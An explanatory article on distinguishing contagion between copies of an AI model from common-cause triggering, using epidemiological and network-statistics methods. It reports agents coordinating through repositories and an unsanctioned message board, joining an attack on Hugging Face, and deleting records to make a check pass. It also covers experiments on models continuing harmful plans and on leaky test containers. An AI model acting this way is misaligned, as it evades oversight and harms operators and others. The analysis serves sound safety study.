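# Distinguishing contagion between AI instances from common-cause triggering

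## What do contagion and common cause mean for copies of an AI model?

Contagion and common cause are two explanations for why many running copies of an AI model misbehave at about the same time. Under contagion, the behavior spreads from one copy to another. Under a common cause, a shared factor triggers it in each copy separately, as when one bad pot of soup sickens several guests. Epidemiologists, social scientists and security investigators have long had to tell the two apart, and have mostly found it difficult. The question arose for AI when companies began running hundreds or thousands of copies of one model at once, on long tasks, with shared files and tools.

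### Weights, copies and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behavior depends on its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the numbers that represent the strength of connections in a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. Once training ends, a company can hold the weights fixed and run as many copies of the model in parallel as its hardware allows.

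Each such run is an instance, or copy, of the model. A copy is one session, with the same weights as every other copy but its own context. The context is everything the session has received or produced so far, including its instructions, messages, the results of its actions and its own earlier output. Copies do not correspond one-to-one with machines, because one chip can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper on what counts as one individual in such systems, discusses the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. An organization's fleet is all the copies it runs over a given period.

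Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, the software around the model, and the model itself. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if they also run in the same software, differences in their behavior must come from context or chance. Chance matters because the program normally picks each next word partly at random, so even two copies with identical contexts can behave differently.

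In ordinary chats, each copy of the model has a separate context. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that, in the short term, a conversation influences only its own continuation, and that the model does not learn from its users in real time. If conversations had no other influence, contagion between copies would be nearly impossible.

This changes when the model is an agent, meaning that it runs inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of planning a step, carrying it out with a tool and observing the outcome. The software turns the model's text into actions and adds the outcomes to its context as text. So when an agent opens a file that another copy wrote, the other copy's words enter its context like any other result, and neither copy's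 weights change.

### Channels, intended and unintended

A channel is any route by which one instance's output can enter another's context. Some channels are there on purpose. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six agents on a shared coding project, gave one of them a set of instructions that pressed it to spread an ideology, and let it do nothing except send direct messages. In some runs the others took up the ideology and wrote it into their memory files. In a companion experiment, agents met briefly and then lost their contexts, and the idea could still survive in the files they left behind. A file therefore lets a copy influence another that starts after the first has stopped. (The overall verdict was mild: a real risk, but a limited one for now.)

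Other channels between copies exist because nobody closed them. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked public software for testing agents, where each run is supposed to be independent. Using the default settings of one tool, mini-SWE-agent, they started two containers (walled-off software environments), placed three newly created markers in one, and read all three from the other. The same attempt failed with another tool, Harbor, which gave each container its own network. The researchers supplied the address themselves and no model took part, so the test shows that the path works but not whether an agent would find it. A wiki, a code repository or a cache (a store of recently fetched files) can also be a channel. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which copies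 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

For contagion, an instance counts as exposed only when it receives another instance's output, so an open channel alone is not enough. An exposed instance may still ignore what it reads and not misbehave. An instance's susceptibility is the probability that it misbehaves, given a particular message or other trigger.

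Susceptibility can be high even in models that seldom misbehave unprompted. Wu and colleagues ran four model setups through 20 scenarios each. Harmful actions occurred in 0 to 5 percent of runs on normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent when the researchers inserted the record of a half-finished harmful job and told the model to continue. That is a strong influence, and a passing remark from another copy would probably have less effect.

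### The counterfactual definition

Contagion from copy A to copy B means that B misbehaved but would not have done so without A's output. This is a counterfactual definition. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) defines contagion among people the same way, as the effect of one person's earlier outcome on another person's later one. In the notation used here, Y(1) is B's outcome with A's output present, and Y(0) is B's outcome with that output removed and all else unchanged. An outcome of 1 is misbehavior and 0 is good behavior, so contagion occurred if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. Because copies act partly at random, the practical test is how much more often B misbehaves with A's output than without it.

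Contagion doesn't require A to intend anything or B to imitate A. For example, it is contagion if A carelessly writes a note saying that some records are duplicates and the note leads B to delete them.

The definition needs care when there are more than two copies. In Ogburn's example, three friends all influence one another, so the effect of one friend on another makes sense only once we specify what the third did. Fleets have the same problem. Suppose A and C each leave a note recommending the same forbidden shortcut, and B reads both and follows the advice. Removing either note alone would not have changed B's behavior, because the other note would remain, but B would have behaved well without both. For a fleet, it is therefore often better to ask how many copies would have misbehaved if no copy's output had reached any other.

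### What else could produce the same pattern

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump because his friend Joey's example inspires him, which is contagion. He might also jump because the two became friends through a shared taste for jumping off bridges, or because both are standing on a bridge that is falling down. Restraining Joey would make Ian less likely to jump if there is contagion, but in the other two cases Ian would jump anyway.

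The collapsing bridge is a common cause, meaning a factor shared by several individuals that makes each one act without influence from the others. For a fleet, it might be a faulty update, a misleading instruction that every copy receives, or a task that nobody can complete honestly. The trigger is the particular input or circumstance that sets off the misbehavior. Anderson makes nearly the same distinction between spread from one agent to another and spread from a shared environment, such as a single code base where all of a company's agents work.

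The shared taste for jumping is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to be in contact. Ogburn describes two students who become friends because each has an injury that ended their running, and who both gain weight because they no longer run. An observer who knew only about the friendship and the weight gain might conclude that one student had influenced the other. Copies of a model have the same weights but different contexts, and similarities in context can bring some of them into contact. For example, copies stuck on the same kind of problem may search the same places for help and meet there.

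Several copies can also misbehave on the same night by chance, with no link between the failures. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1 percent probability of misbehaving on a given night, about ten will do so, and a night with none is very unlikely. Failures need a further explanation only when their number or pattern would rarely arise by chance.

A shared file can be a common cause or a channel for contagion, depending on where its content came from. If an employee wrote a wrong instruction into it, the file is a common cause for the copies that read it. If a copy wrote the instruction, the file is a channel for contagion from that copy to its readers. The list of readers may be identical in both cases. Some cases combine the two, as when a copy finds bad advice on a public website and pastes it into the file. The first copy was set off by an outside trigger, but if the readers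 would never have seen the advice without that copy's action, the step from copy to readers is contagion by the counterfactual definition.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how well something spreads by its reproduction number, R. For a fleet, R is the average number of other instances that one misbehaving instance causes to misbehave. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes R from R0, which assumes that everyone in the population is still susceptible. R suits fleets better than R0 because some copies may be resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread.

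In the simplest case, Wu and colleagues write the number as R = d × q, where d is how many other sessions receive an affected session's output before that session recovers or someone stops it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the behavior. A widely read file makes d large, so R can reach 1 even when q is small. For example, if 500 copies read a note and each has a one-in-500 chance of adopting the behavior, R is 1.

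The value R = 1 is a threshold. If R is 0.5, 100 misbehaving copies cause about 50 more, which cause about 25, and by the seventh round the expected number is below one. In general, one starting case leads on average to R cases in the next round, R² in the one after, and so on. When R is below 1, these averages shrink toward zero, and because cases come in whole numbers, eventually a round has none and the chain ends. The average total, counting the first case, is then 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). *Quantifying viral pandemic potential from experimental transmission studies* gives this formula for viruses. The average chain has two cases at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. When R is above 1, a chain can keep growing until few copies are left to reach, although many chains still die out early by chance.

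A large cluster of cases can form even when R is small. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) define a transmission chain as cases joined by unbroken transmission from one first case, which was infected from outside the population. A cluster of cases close together in place and time may contain several such chains. Their example is monkeypox, which people caught from animals and sometimes passed on. They estimated an R of 0.30 from outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, so every chain would eventually die out, but new ones kept starting. Monkeypox later became about 20 times as common, and the total number of cases was not enough to tell whether it was spreading more between people or more people were catching it from animals. Similarly, if cases rise in a fleet of AI instances, the operator can't tell from the total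 whether the behavior is spreading more between instances or impossible tasks are triggering it in more of them.

R also depends on the setting. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible R0 values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, largely because people in different places meet at different rates. Similarly, a model's R depends on the channels between its instances and the tasks they are given, so the weights alone don't determine it.

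### A thousand copies and a notes file

Suppose a company sets 1,000 copies of one model to work overnight. Each copy has its own batch of customer records and must make the totals agree without deleting anything. The copies share a notes file that only they write in. By morning, 500 copies have read the file and 500 have not. Sixty copies have deleted records, including 50 of the readers (10 percent) and 10 of the non-readers (2 percent). If reading the file had no connection with deleting records, about 30 of the 60 would be readers, and chance alone would produce 50 or more readers less than once in ten million such nights.

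One possible explanation is contagion. Early in the night, a copy could not make its totals agree, deleted the rows that did not fit, saw the check pass, and recorded the trick in the notes file. Other copies read the note and did the same. The ten copies that deleted rows without reading the note found the trick independently, and about ten of the readers would have done so too, which leaves 40 deletions that the notes caused. R is then 40/60, or about 0.67, and the 60 deletions form 20 independent chains with an average of three deletions each.

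In the other explanation, the copies did not influence each other. Some batches contained an error that made honest agreement impossible, and the copies with those batches got stuck. Being stuck led them to look for help in the notes file and also to delete rows, whatever the notes contained. The copies that read the file were therefore the ones already in trouble. On this account, R is zero, and the sixty deletions are sixty separate chains of one deletion each.

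Both stories yield 50 and 10. But if the company removed the notes file and ran the same night again, there would be about 20 deletions under the first story and 60 under the second, so a company that misdiagnoses the cause will make a repair that does little or nothing. OpenAI faced this question in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of its agents found an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late August, Anderson still thought it was unclear how strong the spread among the agents had been.

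## Why is it not enough that agents in contact fail together?

In the notes-file example, copies that read the shared file deleted records five times as often as copies that did not. Differences between the batches can explain that whole gap without contagion.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 batches are hard, with the kind of error that leaves a copy stuck, and the other 600 are easy. Of the 400 copies with hard batches, 350 open the notes file, compared with 150 of the 600 copies with easy batches. Reading the file does not change how often a copy deletes records, which is 14 percent of the time with a hard batch and 0.67 percent of the time (1 in 150) with an easy one.

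| Deletions | Hard batch | Easy batch | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 49 of 350 (14%) | 1 of 150 (0.67%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Non-readers | 7 of 50 (14%) | 3 of 450 (0.67%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

Reading makes no difference within either kind of batch. The overall gap arises because 70 percent of the readers have hard batches and only 10 percent of the non-readers do. Statisticians call this confounding. Difficulty affects both who reads and who deletes, so reading and deleting are correlated although neither causes the other.

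Splitting the copies by difficulty exposes the mistake only if the company knows which batches were hard. Suppose it has to guess, and guesses wrong one time in five. Among the copies it labels hard, readers then delete records 12.7 percent of the time and non-readers 4.8 percent. Among those it labels easy, the rates are 5.6 and 1.0 percent. An analyst who controlled for difficulty using these labels would still see readers failing 2.7 times as often as non-readers in the hard group and 5.4 times as often in the easy group, even though the file caused none of the difference.

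A hidden yes-or-no trait can produce a fivefold gap in deletion rates by itself only if it is at least five times as common among readers as among non-readers and raises the deletion rate at least fivefold. Hard batches meet both conditions here, since they are 7 times as common among readers and raise the deletion rate 21-fold. If the trait were less than five times as common among readers, contagion or something else would have to explain part of the gap.

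### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a version of the problem that remains even when the difficulty of every task is recorded. He asked whether an observer can work out how much people's behavior depends on the average behavior of their group. Shalizi and Thomas summarize his answer as generally no, unless the observer makes strong assumptions about the form of the dependence, and perhaps not even then. Manski called this the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image move together, and someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell from the movements which was leading.

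A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a company runs many large teams of copies, each team on one kind of task. Let y be the probability that a copy misbehaves, x the difficulty of its team's task, and m the share of the team that misbehaves, with

y = a + b·m + c·x.

Here b measures contagion and c measures the direct effect of difficulty. Averaging over a team turns y into m, so m = a + b·m + c·x, and therefore m = (a + c·x)/(1 − b). The team's average depends on difficulty alone, so it adds no information beyond difficulty. A rise in misbehavior of 10 percentage points per step in difficulty fits b = 0 and c = 10, with no contagion, but it fits b = 0.5 and c = 5 equally well, with difficulty adding 5 points directly and the copies' influence on one another doubling the effect. Data on more teams would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same line.

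Manski's observer sees only group averages. A record of who was in contact with whom is more detailed, so one could reasonably hope that it would distinguish contagion from a common cause.

### Why selecting contacts opens a path

Shalizi and Thomas proved that failures shared by agents in contact don't establish contagion if hidden traits affect both contact and behavior. They use a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. In the graph for two copies, A and B, each copy has a hidden trait, such as a batch it cannot finish, with arrows to its own behavior at every time and to the contact between the copies. The arrows to contact represent homophily. Each copy's earlier behavior also has an arrow to its own later behavior. Contagion is one more arrow, from A's earlier behavior to B's later behavior, and it can exist only if the two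 are in contact.

The investigator wants to know the strength of the arrow from A's earlier behavior to B's later behavior. But a second route joins them, going from A's earlier behavior back to A's trait, forward to the contact, back to B's trait and forward to B's later behavior. Two arrows meet at the contact, which makes it a collider. A collider normally blocks a route, because the two causes that meet there are independent. They become statistically dependent once we look only at cases where the event they cause happened. Anyone who studies contagion looks at pairs in contact, and this selection opens the second route.

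Suppose half of all copies have hard batches and half have easy ones, assigned independently. Two copies have a 30 percent chance of coming into contact if their batches are the same kind and a 10 percent chance if they differ. Over all pairs, the batches of copies A and B are independent, but among pairs in contact, three in four have the same kind. Suppose also that copies misbehave at the earlier rates of 14 percent on hard batches and 0.67 percent on easy ones, with no influence between them. Among pairs in contact, B misbehaves 10.4 percent of the time if A did and 7.1 percent if A did not. Over all pairs, B misbehaves 7.3 percent of the time whether or not A did.

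Shalizi and Thomas conclude that the contagion effect is unidentifiable here, because different mixtures of contagion and homophily would produce identical records. More data of the same kind can't help, and neither can accounting for both individuals' earlier behavior, adding a third individual, or letting the ties change over time. The confounding can be removed only if the record contains everything through which the hidden traits affect behavior, or everything through which they affect contact.

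Contagion can also look like a common cause. In another of their simulations, each individual had a fixed trait, 0 or 1, and an initial choice set by a coin flip. Individuals with the same trait were more likely to be in contact, and at each step one individual nearly always copied the choice of a random contact. The trait came to predict the choices even though it had no effect on them, and the association reversed direction within a single run. So if failures in a fleet are more common on hard tasks, the tasks needn't be the direct cause. Copies with hard tasks might mostly read one another's notes, and a trick that one of them found by chance could have spread among them.

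### The dispute over contagious obesity

The best-known argument about this question concerns body weight. In *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, Christakis and Fowler (2007) reconstructed a network of 12,067 people from 1971 to 2003. They used records from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study that had asked participants to name relatives and a close friend so that staff could find the participants again. They then estimated a person's chance of being obese at one examination from that person's age, sex, education and obesity at the previous examination, and from a friend's obesity at both examinations.

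A person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57 percent if a friend they had named became obese. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 6 to 123 percent. The increase was 40 percent for siblings and 37 percent for spouses, and there was no effect between immediate neighbors.

Christakis and Fowler controlled for the friend's earlier weight to account for homophily, because obese people who befriend each other are already alike at the earlier examination. Ogburn objects that a trait can also affect how weight changes afterward. The two injured runners in Ogburn's example gained weight only after they met, so their earlier weights would not have shown what they had in common. Similarly, two agents with impossible tasks may both behave well for hours before either gives up.

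Christakis and Fowler had a cleverer test for shared surroundings. Friendship in their data has a direction, because people sometimes name a friend who doesn't name them. If a new fast-food restaurant made both friends gain weight, who had named whom should not matter. But the increase in risk was 171 percent between mutual friends, and there was no meaningful increase when only the friend had named the person.

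Shalizi and Thomas produced the same kind of asymmetry in a simulation with no influence between people. They simulated a network of 400 people 5,000 times. Similar people were more likely to become acquainted, and each person then named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for those near the middle of the range on a hidden trait. The people named therefore differed systematically from those who named them. The trait also affected the outcome more steeply in some parts of its range than in others. In about 77 percent of the runs, the named friend appeared to affect the namer more than the reverse, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from an unbiased comparison. The apparent effect was strongest between mutual friends, as in Framingham. An investigator who compares writers and readers of agents' files could also mistake such an asymmetry for influence, for example if copies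 prefer to read files from copies that have got further with the work.

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the standard analysis to three things that friends can hardly give each other, using a survey of between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents. A friend's acne appeared to raise the odds of acne by 62 percent, a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47 percent, and friends appeared to influence each other's height. When they adjusted for the adolescents' environment, all three effects shrank and none was statistically significant. Only the height effect had been significant before the adjustment, and it is the hardest of the three to explain by influence.

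*Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) replies to a separate paper, in which the same two critics had looked for contagious obesity in that survey and rejected it. Fowler and Christakis pointed out that the Framingham estimates lay inside the confidence intervals of all five of the critics' analyses. Three of the five had found a significant effect of about the Framingham size. The other two could not rule out zero, but that doesn't show there was no effect. The critics had also treated friendships from the first round of the survey as permanent, which mixes former friends with current ones and dilutes any influence. In the replication by Fowler and Christakis, one extra point of body-mass index in a named friend went with 0.033 extra points in the namer, while one extra point in the namer went with only 0.002 in the named friend. On headaches,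 they thought it quite possible that people pick up complaints from their friends.

They were right about the confidence intervals, but their main positive evidence was again the asymmetry, which can arise without influence. Obesity may well spread between friends to some degree. The Framingham data can't show how much, because they don't include all the traits that both bring friends together and affect their later weight.

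### What network data can still do

Some tests do better than a bare comparison, but they rely on assumptions. Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008), in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, proposed the shuffle test. The analyst keeps the network and the list of those who acted, randomly shuffles the times of their actions among them, and measures again how strongly friends' actions go together. If friends are merely alike, the shuffled data should look much like the real data. If they influence one another, their actions fall closer together in time in the real data than in the shuffled data. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, friends used similar tags, but the test found no sign that they had influenced one another.

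A positive result is harder to interpret. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, ran the shuffle test on users of Yahoo's instant messenger, some of whom had adopted a new mobile application. Friends were 100 to 500 percent more likely to adopt within two days of each other than when adoption times were shuffled. But friends who share a taste for new gadgets may also want them at the same time, so the researchers did further analysis.

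They had data on 27.4 million users and 46 characteristics of each, from age and location to the kinds of pages the person viewed. From these they estimated every user's probability of having a friend who had already adopted. They then paired each user who had such a friend with one who was about equally likely to have one but did not, and compared how often the two groups adopted. In the first comparison, users with an adopter friend looked nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen partners, but about three times as likely as matched partners. For users with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one. Overall, influence could account for at most 49.8 percent of the adoptions among people with an adopter friend.

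The words "at most" are justified only if the factors left unmeasured mostly make friends more alike, so that the true influence is smaller than the estimate. Matching removes the effect of the 46 characteristics and of anything that goes along with them, but friends may also have seen the same advertisement. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, call matching invalid wherever hidden traits affect both friendship and behavior. The two positions are compatible if we read 49.8 percent as an upper limit, with little known about how far below it the true influence lies.

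Shalizi and McFowland's own method recovers the hidden traits from the network itself. If similar individuals form ties, then individuals with similar patterns of ties probably have similar traits. The analyst first estimates each individual's "location", which may be membership in a cluster or a point in an abstract space, and then fits an equation of the form

later behavior = constant + α·(own earlier behavior) + β·(contacts' earlier behavior) + γ·(estimated location) + noise.

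They proved that the bias in their estimate of β, the strength of influence, vanishes as the network grows, and exponentially fast when the network consists of clusters. This was the first proof that influence can be measured from purely observational data despite hidden homophily, but the conditions are strict. The network must have formed exactly as the model assumes, the analyst must know which model is right and how many clusters there are, and any other lasting trait that affects behavior must be unrelated to location. The bias can still be large in a network of any given size.

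This method would not work with the notes file. With a single file, the network shows only whether each copy read it, and 150 of the readers had easy batches. The pattern of contacts could reflect the difficulty of the batches only if the copies had many files to choose from.

Research on widowhood offers a comparison that suits fleets better. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study that added a third person, an ex-wife, who resembles the subject as much as the contact does but has no influence on the subject. The association with the third person shows how much similarity alone produces, and a stronger association with the real contact suggests influence. For the notes file, the equivalent of the third person would be copies that opened it before anyone had written the trick in it. These copies also went looking for help but found none. If they deleted records as often as later readers did,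 the note probably didn't cause the deletions. This assumes that early and late readers had similar tasks.

Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a test that avoids selecting on contact. The analyst randomly splits everyone into two halves, checks whether one half's earlier behavior helps predict the other half's later behavior, and repeats this over many splits. In their graph, only contagion could produce this predictive link, though they warn that the test may rarely detect anything. But their graph has no outside trigger, such as a faulty update to a fleet. If the update reached some copies before others, one half's failures would help predict the other's even without contagion.

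All of these tests need more individuals than they would if the individuals were independent, because observations of connected individuals partly duplicate one another. Ogburn gives the effective sample size for estimating an average as n/(1 + b/σ²), where σ² is the variance of one observation and b is the average, over individuals, of each one's total covariance with all the others. Suppose 1,000 copies work in 20 teams of 50, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two teammates and none between teams. Then b/σ² is 49 × 0.2 = 9.8, and the 1,000 copies give about as much information as 93 independent ones. The earlier figure of less than one in ten million for the notes file was based on the deletions being independent. If whole teams tend to read or delete together, coincidence is a good deal more likely than that.

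### What changes when the individuals are agents

Contagion is hard to distinguish from common causes in studies of people, mainly because nobody can record everything that matters about a person. The operator of a fleet can come much closer, because the copies have the same weights and the operator can log each one's full context up to the moment it opens the notes file. Any trait that might lead a copy to open the file, such as being stuck, has to act through that context. So the log can meet one of Shalizi and Thomas's two conditions, by containing everything through which hidden traits affect contact. The model's internal computation needs no separate record for this purpose, since it follows from the weights, the context and chance.

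There are exceptions. A slow server might stop some copies from opening the file and also make their work fail, without leaving any trace in the copies or the logs. Unrecorded channels cause the opposite error. If some "non-readers" picked up the trick from a cache, they would fail more often too, and the file would seem less harmful than it was. How far read and write logs can rule out such channels is a question about provenance.

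A more ordinary difficulty is that almost every context is unique. Forty-six yes-or-no characteristics already allow about 70 trillion combinations, and an agent's context may run to many thousands of words, so no reader will have an exact match among the non-readers. The investigator has to reduce each context to a few measures, such as the number of failed attempts so far, and errors in those measures reintroduce confounding, as the wrong labels did in the notes-file example. An operator can improve the measures in ways that a sociologist can't, though, for example by giving the same batch to fresh copies with no shared file and counting how many delete records.

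Even with logging, agents choose what to read, and their choices depend on how the work is going. The more trouble drives copies to open the file, the fewer troubled copies remain for comparison. The table above has only 50 copies with hard batches that didn't open it, and 7 of them deleted records. Even with perfect labels and independent copies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of reading on copies with hard batches runs from about half the deletion rate to about double, so the data can't rule out that the note doubled the deletions. If all 400 copies with hard batches had opened the file, there would be no comparison, and the operator would have to run the night again and withhold the file from some of them at random.

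## How can shared weights make contagion and common cause both true?

A single failure can require both contagion and a common cause, though so far they have been treated as rival explanations. Perhaps a note that recommends deleting rows influences only copies that are already stuck, and few stuck copies think of deleting rows until they read it. Rerunning the night without just the notes or just the hard batches would then prevent most of the deletions.

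Copies of one model are especially prone to both common-cause triggering and contagion because they share the same weights. People differ, so a rumor that convinces one person may not convince the next, but two copies with the same context and software have exactly the same probability of misbehaving. An impossible task that pushes one copy toward cheating will push others in the same position just as hard. Similarly, a message that persuades a stuck copy 40 percent of the time will persuade copies that are stuck in the same way about as often.

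### Causes that need each other

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of how causes work together. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. A disease can have several such sets, and a set doesn't produce the disease if any of its conditions is missing. The inherited disorder phenylketonuria is a common illustration. Children who have it can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein, and on an ordinary diet they usually develop severe intellectual disability. A special diet from birth largely prevents this. The disability requires both the gene and the ordinary diet, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

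For a copy that deletes records, one set might consist of the model's weights, a hard batch, another copy's note and an unlucky random choice of words. Another set might lack the note. Suppose that a shared trigger, such as a hard batch, and a message from another copy give these probabilities of misbehavior:

| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.1% | 3% |
| Trigger | 2% | 40% |

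Of 1,000 copies with both the trigger and the message, 400 misbehave. Without the message, 20 would have misbehaved, so removing it prevents 380 failures, or 95 percent. Without the trigger, 30 would have misbehaved, so removing it prevents 370, or 92.5 percent. The two shares add up to 187.5 percent because most of the failures required both causes, and removing either one prevents them.

We can work out roughly how many. One copy in the 1,000 would have misbehaved anyway. The trigger alone was enough for 19 more, and the message alone for another 29. That leaves 351 copies that needed both. (This assumes that neither cause ever improves a copy's behavior. If either cause alone would have been enough for some copies, the number that needed both is higher, up to 370.)

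By the counterfactual definition, all 380 failures that needed the message are contagion. But calling the incident "95 percent contagion" would be misleading, since most readers would assume that everything else accounted for only 5 percent. Dividing the 351 equally between the causes would attribute 51 percent to the message and 49 percent to the trigger, but neither share predicts what any repair would achieve. It is more useful to report how many failures each repair would avert by itself, and how many both would avert together, which here is 399 of 400.

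The figure for the trigger assumes that the message stays in place when the trigger is removed. In a real fleet, the trigger may also have caused a copy to write the message. In that case, fixing the hard batches before the night begins would remove both causes and leave about one failure per 1,000 copies. Deleting only the message would leave the trigger in place and about 20 failures per 1,000. A trigger can also lead copies to the messages, as apparently happened with OpenAI agents that were already cheating when they found the message board.

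How important a cause looks also depends on how much it varies between copies. If every copy has the trigger and half read the message, those that read it misbehave 20 times as often as those that didn't, and the incident looks like contagion. If every copy reads the message and half have the trigger, those with the trigger misbehave 13 times as often as those without, and the trigger seems to explain nearly everything. The weights are the same throughout a fleet, so comparing its copies can't reveal how much the weights contribute. To measure that, the operator would have to give a different model the same tasks and messages.

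### How a trigger changes the reproduction number

A simple rate model shows how the two causes combine over time. The rate at which a well-behaved copy starts to misbehave is

s + c × q,

where s is the spontaneous rate, c is the rate at which the copy receives messages from misbehaving copies, and q is its susceptibility to one such message. At the start of the night c is zero, so every early failure is spontaneous. As more copies misbehave and write messages, c rises and the second term can overtake the first. If s is 0.1 percent per hour, q is 10 percent and a copy receives one such message an hour, contagion is already 100 times as important as spontaneous failure.

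A trigger that all the copies share can raise both s and q. In the example above, it raises the probability of spontaneous misbehavior from 0.1 to 2 percent. It also raises the probability that a message converts a copy that would otherwise have behaved well, from about 2.9 to about 38.8 percent. If each misbehaving copy's message reaches ten others, R is about 0.29 without the trigger, and an average chain has 1.4 cases. With the trigger, R is about 3.9, so the behavior can spread through the fleet. The channel and the message are the same with or without the trigger. An investigator who traced the cases that night would find real contagion, even though fixing the batches would end it.

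Even a tiny s is enough to start a chain in a large fleet. Wu and colleagues give the probability of at least one spontaneous case in M decisions as 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the probability per decision. If p is one in 100,000, the probability of at least one case in 300,000 decisions is 95 percent. They caution that the formula treats decisions as independent, but shared instructions and a shared model version can make failures cluster.

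### Starting a harmful plan and continuing one

The same researchers, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, used this kind of model in September 2026 to explain how a group of agents gets out of control. They divide the process into three parts. In accidental mutation, a session starts on a harmful plan that it didn't receive from anyone. In contagion, another session receives and adopts the plan. In recovery, an affected session notices what it is doing and stops, or someone shuts it down. A recovered session has no lasting immunity.

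Their experiment measured how much more readily a model continues a harmful plan than starts one. The 20 scenarios covered work such as customer refunds, software releases and the preservation of legal records. Each gave the model two tools for inspecting the situation, one for taking a specific harmful action and one for applying a safe remedy. The researchers produced the harmful plans with a version of Qwen-27B that seldom refused requests. It received a harmful request and inspected the situation, and the record ended just before it took the harmful action. The model under test then received this record as its own recent history and was told only to continue. In a second condition it received only the harmful request, and in a third, a legitimate task. A protected log counted only harmful actions that the tested model itself carried out.

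| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The record included the original request, so the difference between the last two columns measures what the half-finished work added. For DeepSeek, the half-finished work turned nine scenarios from harmless to harmful and none the other way. For Qwen, two scenarios changed in one direction and one in the other, which could easily be chance. So a model's refusal of a harmful request is weak evidence that it would refuse to finish the same job for another copy.

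Wu and colleagues also cut the records short. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs in which the shortened record still contained a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 runs in which the record broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. DeepSeek did no harm with any shortened record, but it never completed the safe remedy either. It ran out of time in 22 of 60 runs and left the rest unresolved, so the absence of harm isn't evidence of resistance.

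These results roughly fill in the top row of the table of triggers and messages. Misbehavior is rare with neither cause and common with a strong message alone. The bottom row remains empty because the researchers did not add a separate trigger, such as an impossible task. The results also provide little evidence about whether copies are especially susceptible to one another. Only the Qwen model received a record from its own weights, and it already complied with direct requests so often that the record could hardly increase its misbehavior.

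The other half of the study, the audit that included the two mini-SWE-agent containers, covered 14 deployments of agent-testing software, from coding tools to systems that control a browser or a phone. The researchers found that in SWE-bench Pro, a scoring system, one attempt could overwrite files in another's workspace. Several browser tests shared application accounts, which could carry text from one run to the next, though the researchers did not show that this happened. Other deployments closed such routes. Inspect switched off networking in its containers, and τ-bench loaded fresh data for every trial. The researchers chose the deployments deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common open channels are.

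Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect the two halves of their study. They showed that some channels exist and that models will continue harmful work, but no agent found a channel and used it to send a harmful plan that made another agent misbehave. They did not reconstruct the OpenAI incidents. They also did not measure how often harmful plans arise naturally, since zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9 percent. Each model faced each condition only once per scenario.

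### Models that fail alike without contact

Models can make the same mistakes even when no channel connects them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

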